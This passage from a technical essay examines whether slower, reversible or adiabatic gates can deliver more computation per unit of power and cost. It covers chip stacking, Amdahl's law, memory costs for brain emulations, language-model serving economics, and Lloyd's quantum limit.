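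| Ordinary, best voltage | 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules | 25× |
| Adiabatic, normal voltage | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules | 320× |
| Adiabatic, best voltage | 9.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules | 2,400× |

Adiabatic switching is about 100 times better when each kind of gate runs at its own best voltage, which is the fairest comparison. Frank and Edwards also give a figure of 405 times, with both kinds at 0.245 volts.

The study also reproduces the square-root relationship. On a logarithmic chart of frequency against power, the curves for adiabatic gates are half as steep as those for ordinary gates at normal voltages. If the power limit rises a hundredfold, ordinary gates can switch 100 times as often, but adiabatic gates only ten times as often. The adiabatic advantage therefore shrinks tenfold, so the large factors in the table apply to chips that use very little power. A chip near 100 watts per square centimetre, roughly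 the limit of air cooling by Frank's 2003 estimate, would gain far less.

Frank and Edwards call these results preliminary. They do not account for current that tunnels through the insulation of the control electrode, or for the extra gates that reversible designs need. At 0.245 volts, the energy in a transistor's channel is only about 27 kT, low enough that thermal noise may already cause errors. They also modelled the power supply separately and without a realistic load. The study is good evidence that the physics of switching allows a large gain at low power, but it gives little indication of how much of that gain a complete computer would keep.

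### Getting the heat out of a stack

Stacking is the most likely way to get many more gates at a fixed size, and it makes heat harder to remove. If heat can leave only through the surface of the chip, a stack of n layers may produce no more heat than one layer did. Ordinary gates at a fixed voltage must then run n times more slowly, and the extra layers add no throughput. Adiabatic gates have to slow down only by the square root of n:

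| Layers | Speed of ordinary gates | Total operations | Speed of adiabatic gates | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 100 | 1/100 | 1 | 1/10 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 1/100,000 | 1 | 1/316 | 316 |

In *Optimal adiabatic scaling and the processor-in-memory-and-storage architecture (OAS+PIMS)*, Debenedictis, Cook and colleagues present the rule as a way to extend chips into the third dimension. *Scaling to Nanotechnology Limits with the PIMS Computer Architecture* (2015) goes further and concludes that a three-dimensional structure requires adiabatic principles to keep the power through its surface constant.

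The bottom row of the table is an example DeBenedictis gave in 2014. A one-centimetre cube filled with gates 100 nanometres wide holds 10¹⁵ of them. They would run at about 10 megahertz and do about 300 times as much work as a single layer of gates using the same power.

Leakage makes this example much harder than the square root suggests. If each gate leaked as much as the example gate above, 10¹⁵ of them would leak 100 kilowatts, a thousand times the heat that air can carry away from a square centimetre. With the leakage that Frank assumed in 2003, the cube would leak only about 4 milliwatts. So the rule for stacks is useful only with switches that turn off far more completely than those in today's fast logic. The layers also have to be cheap. If each one costs as much as a separate chip, 100 layers do ten times the work for 100 times the hardware cost, and the owner gains only if the energy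 or space saved is worth more than the extra hardware.

Reversible chips may also make better use of space. According to Quanta Magazine, a machine that produces less heat needs less cooling, so its chips can be packed closer together. Data then travels a shorter distance.

Fluid can also carry heat out from the interior. Hanson considers whole cities full of computers, where branching pipes carry cold fluid close to every point inside and bring the hot fluid out. Such a city can grow large even though its volume grows faster than its surface, because in some branching designs the share of the volume taken up by pipes grows only with the logarithm of the total volume. Each time the city doubles in size, the same additional share of its volume goes to a new, larger kind of pipe. This holds for a constant fluid temperature and pressure and a constant amount of cooling per unit volume. The pressure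 lost along the pipes also grows logarithmically.

If such pipes work inside a stack, a price for removing heat replaces the limit on total heat. The cost of cooling is then included in p, the price of a joule, and the owner runs the gates at the speed where the rental cost equals the combined cost of energy and cooling. But small channels are harder to build than city pipes, and they take up volume that could have held gates.

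Hanson infers from the equal split of the budget that cooling pipes would fill roughly half the volume of these cities. This inference is less well supported than the split itself, because the energy half of the budget also pays for generating and delivering power, and a dollar spent on pipes need not take up the same space as a dollar spent on gates. Pipes could fill much less than half of the city, or more than half.

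Running the hardware hotter would not make removing its heat much easier. Heat flows out faster when the hardware is hotter than its surroundings, but *The Age of Em* points out that nearly adiabatic hardware also produces heat roughly in proportion to its temperature, because the heat it must give off equals the entropy it creates times its temperature.

### Hanson's estimate of the slowdown

Hanson expected progress to slow in steps, with each revolution in hardware making further gains worth less. The first step was parallel computing, which requires software that is harder to write, and the industry was still adjusting to it in 2013. He expected the second within about a decade, when chips with many layers would force programmers to keep data close to the processor that uses it. The third was the need to split gains between speed and energy. He doubted that the three together would slow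 the rate of effective gains by more than a factor of four over the next half century.

He said this meant that whatever people expected from 50 more years of Moore's law would probably happen within 200 years. On his own assumptions that is an upper bound, because it applies the full fourfold slowdown from the start. If progress continued at its old rate until 2035 and then at half that rate, the gains once expected in the 50 years after 2013 would take 78 years.

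He does not say how the factor of four divides among the steps. In *The Age of Em*, reversibility accounts for a factor of two, which leaves another factor of two for parallel software and layered chips. *The Age of Em* also applies the halving only to active devices, not to memory. That makes sense because a memory cell spends most of its time holding data rather than switching, so cheaper cells can bring nearly their full benefit.

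The estimate assumes that gates keep getting cheaper at close to the old rate, and the splitting argument then halves that rate. If a new node makes transistors only 6 percent cheaper a year, as A14 would even if wafer prices stayed constant, the decline is already more than five times slower than the old 30 percent. Splitting would reduce it to about 3 percent. The main limit on progress would then be the cost of making gates, which has no obvious connection to a factor of two or four. But better designs and formats have kept performance per dollar for AI chips rising quickly, so the effective gains Hanson had in mind have not yet slowed as much as the decline in gate costs.

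For brain emulation, Hanson doubts that the relevant rate would slow by much more than a factor of two. A brain already works in parallel and keeps its memory next to its processing, so an emulation should lose little from the first two steps and mainly face the third. Hanson also expects emulations to use little power. He estimates that a brain erases over a million bits per synapse in the time a neuron takes to react, far more than its logic seems to need. He infers that an emulation running at human speed on reversible hardware would use much less than the brain's 20 watts. Using less power would make an emulation less expensive at a given date, but would not change how quickly its cost falls. If progress continued at the old rate until 2035 and at half that rate afterwards, computing costs would reach the level Moore's law would have reached in 2063 in about 2091.

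## What many slow gates can and cannot do

In Hanson's calculation, N gates running at speed s are worth Ns, so an operation is worth the same on a slow gate as on a fast one. This is reasonable only if the owner can divide the work among more gates as each one slows down. Even then, running gates slowly can tie up more memory, require more communication and make people wait longer for results.

### Serial and parallel work

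Work is parallel if several processors can do parts of it at the same time, and serial if each step needs the result of the step before. Searching a million documents for a word is parallel. A weather forecast is partly serial. The computer can work on different regions at once, but it has to calculate the weather at noon before the weather at one o'clock.

Amdahl's law gives the most that extra processors can speed up a fixed piece of work. If a share σ of the work is serial, n processors finish it faster than one processor by a factor of

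$$\frac{1}{\sigma + (1-\sigma)/n}$$

If 5 percent of a program's work must be done serially, 100 processors can run it about 17 times as fast as one, and no number of processors can run it more than 20 times as fast.

Amdahl (1967) made the argument without equations. He estimated that managing data accounted for 40 percent of the instructions computers executed, and this work appeared to be sequential. A specialised machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size, so parallel processing could raise throughput at most five- to sevenfold.

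The formula assumes that the extra processors are as fast as the first. Slow gates do worse, because the serial part then takes longer than it did before. In the previous section's example, gates became 100 times cheaper, and the owner bought 100 times as many and ran them at a tenth of the speed. The table shows how much faster a job that used to run on one processor would finish:

| Serial share | All processors slow | One fast processor kept for the serial part |
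|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10× | 10× |
| 1% | 5.0× | 9.2× |
| 5% | 1.7× | 6.9× |
| 10% | 0.9× | 5.3× |
| 25% | 0.4× | 3.1× |

If all the processors are slow, a job with a serial share above one eleventh takes longer than it did on the old machine. The threshold is lower for jobs that already used many processors. A job that used 1,000 takes longer if its serial share is above about one in 10,000.

Keeping a few gates fast avoids most of this loss. A gate running at the old speed wastes ten times as much energy per operation as a slow one, but it does only the serial part of the work. If that part is 10 percent of the operations, the average energy wasted per operation is 1.9 times that of the slow gates alone, still less than a fifth of what the old machine wasted.

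Larger problems also tend to have a smaller serial share, and Justin Rattner of Intel points out in a note to a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper that scaling up the problem can make that share negligible. An owner with many unrelated jobs doesn't need to divide any of them. The 100 slow processors can run 100 jobs at once and finish ten times as many per day as the old machine, although each job takes ten times as long.

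### The energy cost of a deadline

Konopik, Korten and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental energy cost of finite-time parallelizable computing*, calculated how much energy parallel work saves when there is a deadline. They start from the finite-time version of Landauer's limit, in which an operation lasting a time t uses kT ln 2 + a/t. A problem requires N operations within a fixed time D. A serial machine has to fit them in one after another, so each can last only D/N. An ideal parallel machine adds processors in proportion to the problem. It has bN of them, each doing 1/b operations however large the problem is. The energy per operation is then

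$$E_{\text{serial}} = kT\ln 2 + \frac{aN}{D} \qquad\qquad E_{\text{parallel}} = kT\ln 2 + \frac{a}{bD}$$

On the serial machine, a problem 10 times as large uses 10 times as much energy per operation, or 100 times as much in total. On the parallel machine, the energy per operation stays the same, so the total rises only 10 times. With 100 times the energy, the serial machine can therefore solve a problem 10 times as large, and the parallel machine one 100 times as large. The parallel machine's result is consistent with the square-root rule for throughput at a given power, because that rule applies when the number of gates is fixed, and here the owner adds gates as the power increases.

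If a share σ of the operations is serial, the machine can save energy by giving that part more of the available time. With the best division of time, Konopik and colleagues find

$$E = kT\ln 2 + \frac{a}{bD}\left(\sigma\sqrt{bN} + \sqrt{1-\sigma}\right)^2$$

The serial part starts to dominate when σ is larger than about 1/√(bN). For bN equal to one million, the part of the energy that depends on speed is:

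| Serial share | Energy relative to fully parallel work |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 4 |
| 1% | 120 |
| 10% | 10,000 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 |

Even work that is 10 percent serial uses about 100 times less of this energy than fully serial work.

Parallel programs also do extra operations, such as distributing data and collecting results, so every processor has to work faster to meet the same deadline. If the extra operations equal the original work, the Landauer part of the energy doubles, but the part that depends on speed quadruples, because there are twice as many operations and each is twice as fast. A parallel machine can therefore use more energy than a serial one on small problems. On large problems it still uses less, as long as the extra operations grow more slowly than the number of processors to the power 3/2. Under that limit, the overhead can eventually exceed the useful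 work many times over.

The estimate for real electronics is less convincing. Konopik and colleagues used measurements of Intel's Xeon Phi, a 60-core processor running at 1.09 gigahertz. A 32-bit operation used 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules, or 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per bit, excluding memory transfers. From this they estimate the coefficient a at about 10⁻²⁰ joule-seconds, or about 2.5 kT seconds at room temperature (dividing the rounded figures gives 1.3 × 10⁻²⁰). This is over 100,000 times the coefficient of the adiabatic gate in the earlier examples, partly because each operation on a processor switches many gates.

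A measurement at one speed cannot show that energy is proportional to speed. At one operation per second, the formula gives an energy only four or five times the Landauer limit, but a real Xeon Phi running that slowly at its usual voltage would use just as much switching energy per operation as it does at full speed, and it would leak for much longer. The comparison of serial and parallel machines holds for hardware whose waste does fall in proportion to speed, but the value of a for the Xeon Phi cannot be used to predict how much energy a slow version of that chip would use.

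The model also leaves out the price of hardware. With the Xeon Phi's value of *a*, the serial machine can perform 10¹⁰ operations with one joule in one second, and the ideal parallel machine about 7 × 10¹⁹. The parallel machine would need a separate processor for every operation. If each were a single transistor costing a billionth of a dollar, together they would cost $70 billion. The researchers' plain-language account, *Parallel computers are fundamentally more energy efficient than serial computers*, acknowledges that their result replaces unlimited growth in energy per operation with unlimited growth in the number of cores.

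Konopik and colleagues include the energy used by supporting equipment, such as memory and networks, but assume it stays constant as the problem grows. That is optimistic for a machine whose number of processors grows with the problem. They also assume that leakage per operation is the same for both machines, because the supply voltage falls in proportion to speed. With ordinary transistors, the voltage cannot fall far in this way because it soon reaches the threshold voltage.

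### Memory and the slowest useful speed

A computation has to hold its data until it finishes. If each gate needs memory that costs m per second, the cost of an operation becomes

$$\frac{R+m}{s} + p\,a\,s \qquad \text{with a minimum of} \qquad 2\sqrt{(R+m)\,p\,a}$$

Memory therefore has the same effect as leakage. Suppose memory and gates cost the same at first, and then gates become 100 times cheaper while the cost of memory stays the same. The cost of an operation falls only 1.4-fold. It would fall tenfold if memory also became 100 times cheaper.

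The memory needed per gate depends on what the extra gates do. If 100 times as many gates, each running at a tenth of the speed, all work on one job, it finishes in a tenth of the time and releases its memory sooner. If the job cannot use more gates than before, it runs and occupies its memory for ten times as long. The owner can run other jobs on the remaining gates, but each needs its own memory.

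Brain emulations are a good example, because an emulated mind has to keep its memories however slowly it runs. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains how Hanson estimated the speed of the slowest ones. An emulation that runs twice as fast needs about twice as much processing hardware but about the same amount of memory. Slowing down saves a lot of money while processing is the main cost, and very little once memory is. The slowest useful speed should therefore be roughly where the two costs are equal. In the table, 1 is the cost of the memory for a year in the middle column, and the cost of processing for an hour of thought in the right-hand column:

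| Speed, relative to the point where costs are equal | Cost of a calendar year | Cost of an hour of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 101 |

At speeds below the point of equal costs, slowing down by another factor of ten cuts the yearly bill by less than half but makes each hour of thought more than five times as expensive.

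Hanson's middle estimate of the slowest useful speed was a ten-billionth of human speed, at which one second of thought would take about 300 years. His range ran from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth of human speed. The estimate depends on the ratio between memory and processing prices. Grace says the two prices had fallen at roughly similar rates. A participant in a discussion on Overcoming Bias read a graph of working-memory prices as showing a fairly constant ratio for sixty years. In the twenty years before that, processing prices had fallen faster than memory prices, which would have raised the slowest useful speed.

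This minimum speed applies to the mind, not to the gates. A very slow emulation could take turns on a processor with billions of others, while the gates ran at whatever speed was cheapest. It would still need its own memory, even between turns.

### Communication between slow processors

Slower gates make distance less of a problem. Light travels 30 centimetres during one cycle of a 1-gigahertz clock and 30 metres during one cycle of a 10-megahertz clock, so slower processors can be further apart and still wait no more cycles for each other's messages. But splitting a job among more processors usually means more messages, and each message uses energy.

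Very large reversible computers have a further problem. *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) considers machines that receive power only through their surface and spread it over their whole volume. Each processor then has so little energy to drive its computation that the computation steps backwards almost as often as forwards. If b is the net fraction of steps that go forwards, independent work proceeds at a rate proportional to b.

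Two processors that need to exchange data must be at the same point at the same time. A processor that arrives early usually drifts back, because waiting is not reversible and so it cannot wait. The chance of finding both at the meeting point is roughly b², and the rate of exchanges is proportional to that chance. If b is one in 100, a net step of independent work takes about 100 moves, a meeting of two processors takes about 10,000, and a meeting of three takes about a million.

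Earley suggests limiting how many processors can communicate at any time and giving those a larger share of the energy. The problem arises only when a machine uses much less than kT to drive each step. The adiabatic gate in the earlier examples wastes nearly 5,000 kT per operation at 250 megahertz, so the problem would barely affect near-term reversible chips. It matters most for very large, very slow machines, where reversible computing has its largest theoretical advantage.

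### Training and serving language models

Language models combine parallel and serial work. They read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculate each new token using billions of stored numbers called parameters.

In training, a computer processes many examples in parallel at each step, but the steps must run one after another because each starts with the parameters adjusted in the previous one. Even so, a step leaves a lot of time for slow gates. Suppose a training run has 100,000 steps and lasts 100 days, so that each step takes 86 seconds. A model with 80 layers and four multiplications in sequence per layer does about 640 in a row per step, including the backward pass. If enough processors shared the examples, each multiplication could take over a tenth of a second. Training could therefore use much slower gates, if the network between the processors could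 handle the extra traffic. Larger batches of examples can also reduce the number of steps, but only up to a point.

A computer running a trained language model can process all the tokens of a user's prompt in parallel, but it has to write the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) models the writing phase in detail. To produce a token, the chips read the model's parameters from memory and do the arithmetic. They need to read the parameters only once for a whole batch of users, so larger batches make each token cheaper. If the model uses 16-bit numbers and the prompts are short, the arithmetic on Nvidia's H100 takes as long as reading the parameters when a batch has about 300 users.

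Using more chips speeds up the reading and the arithmetic, but the chips must exchange results several times per layer. With 80 layers and four exchanges in each, a fixed delay of 6.8 microseconds per exchange adds 2.2 milliseconds to every token. Beyond a certain number of chips, adding more slows generation. In the simpler version of Erdil's model, Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, reaches its top speed of 234 tokens per second on 26 H100s. Without these delays, speed could quadruple for every doubling of the cost per token.

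Measurements show how expensive it is to serve one user quickly. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) reports the performance of a model with 9 billion parameters on one H100:

| Users at once | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, whole chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 34 |
| 245 | 10 | 2,400 |

Serving 245 users at once instead of one makes each token about 70 times cheaper, while each user's text arrives only three and a half times more slowly. In *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026) fitted a formula to delays on H100s and the newer B200s and found that cost rises ever more steeply as delay approaches the hardware's minimum. In their model, when hardware is a large part of the cost, a seller with separate fast and slow tiers earns 26 to 66 percent more than one with the best single tier.

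Companies already charge extra for speed. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic introduced a fast mode for its model Claude Opus 4.6 that was 2.5 times as fast and cost six times the normal price (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of twice the normal rate for running that later model at up to 2.5 times the speed. These prices are for different models, so the drop doesn't show that speed became cheaper to provide.

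Such premiums matter for Hanson's argument because they contradict the assumption that every operation is worth the same. Suppose the value of an operation is proportional to sᵅ, so that a larger α means people care more about speed. The owner then wants the lowest cost per unit of value, (R/s + pas)/sᵅ. When gates become 100 times cheaper:

| α | Best speed falls | Value per dollar rises |
|---|---|---|
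| 0 | 10-fold | 10-fold |
| ½ | 10-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 1 or more | no best speed: faster is always better | depends on the top speed |

Erdil found that an α of about 3 best explained the speeds at which companies were serving open models. A customer who just breaks even on Anthropic's fast mode has an α of about 2 at the February premium and about 0.8 at the later one. These values refer to the speed of tokens, not gates, and the two can differ. For Llama 3 70B, Erdil calculates that a batch of 127 users is efficient, and in that batch arithmetic takes less than half as long as reading the parameters. The arithmetic circuits could therefore run at half speed without delaying any tokens. For work that nobody is waiting for, such as processing documents overnight, α is close to zero and slow gates lose little value.

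Some serial work can also become parallel. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once and keeps those before the first one it rejects. If the draft has five tokens and the large model accepts each with 80 percent probability, one check yields about 3.4 tokens on average. Erdil calculates that at this acceptance rate, Llama 3 70B runs 66 percent faster at the same cost per token, and a model with 405 billion parameters runs twice as fast.

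The need for memory is harder to avoid. While a model writes, it keeps a record of the text so far, called the KV cache. For Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, Erdil puts this at 36 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens, nearly half the memory of an H100. Each user needs a separate cache, so larger batches don't lower its cost per user. Reading the cache alone costs about $6 per million tokens written. If the model wrote ten times more slowly, each answer would occupy this memory for ten times as long, as with emulations. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about a sixth of the size per token, so better design can greatly reduce the problem.

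### Why emulations should suffer less

Hanson expects brain emulation to lose less than most software because the brain already works in parallel. Brain cells are also much slower than electronics. According to *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while signals on circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light. In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson therefore expects the cost of an emulation to rise roughly in proportion to its speed up to perhaps a million times human speed, and more steeply above that.

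Hanson's argument is strong for emulations running at human speed. A gate running at only 10 megahertz does 10,000 successive operations in a millisecond, roughly the time in which a neuron fires. An emulation running a million times faster would have to simulate that millisecond in a nanosecond, but the gate would need 100 nanoseconds for a single operation. Very fast emulations would therefore still need fast gates, and using slow ones would lower the top speed at which emulations are still cheap.

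### Lloyd's quantum limit

Quantum mechanics sets a different kind of limit, under which slow gates have no advantage. A system with an average energy E above its lowest possible energy needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a completely distinguishable state. Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, or about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, counts each such change as an operation, which gives

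$$\text{operations per second} \le \frac{2E}{\pi\hbar}$$

If a computer divides its energy among N gates, each gate gets E/N and can run at most 1/N as fast. The total is the same for a few fast gates as for many slow ones. With 100 times as many gates, the two limits compare as follows:

| What stays fixed | Speed of each gate | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| Energy held in the gates (Lloyd) | 1/100 | 1 |
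| Power lost as heat (adiabatic gates) | 1/10 | 10 |

Lloyd's limit concerns the energy a gate holds while it works, whereas the dissipation trade-off concerns the energy it loses. A gate running at half speed needs to hold half as much energy, so the same energy supports twice as many gates, and the total number of operations per second stays the same. But an adiabatic gate at half speed uses a quarter of the power, so the same power supports four times as many gates and twice as many operations per second. Lloyd describes the energy in his limit as an investment, which a reversible computer can take from a battery and return after the operation.

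Lloyd's limit is easy to confuse with the dissipation formula because both contain an energy proportional to speed. Konopik and colleagues suggest that Planck's constant may be the lowest possible value of the dissipation coefficient a. Lloyd's limit alone does not imply this, since the energy it requires need not turn into heat.

Lloyd's limit is also far from constraining real chips. It requires a gate running at 1 gigahertz to hold only 1.7 × 10⁻²⁵ joules, and the signal in the earlier example gate holds three billion times as much. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) explains that each gate in an ordinary electronic computer moves millions of electrons.

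Energy alone may not set a general limit on computing speed. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a quantum computer whose state is a wave spread over many steps of the calculation. Each step changes the state only slightly, so the machine can carry out any number of gates while passing through about three completely distinguishable states. As a result, its speed relative to its energy has no upper bound. Jordan concludes that a firm limit on speed also requires limits on how densely matter can store information and how fast signals can travel.

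Heat would force even a computer running at Lloyd's limit to slow down. Lloyd calculates that a one-kilogram computer using all its mass as energy could do 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. But it would make errors, and removing them would release about 4 × 10²⁶ watts of heat, slightly more than the Sun gives off.
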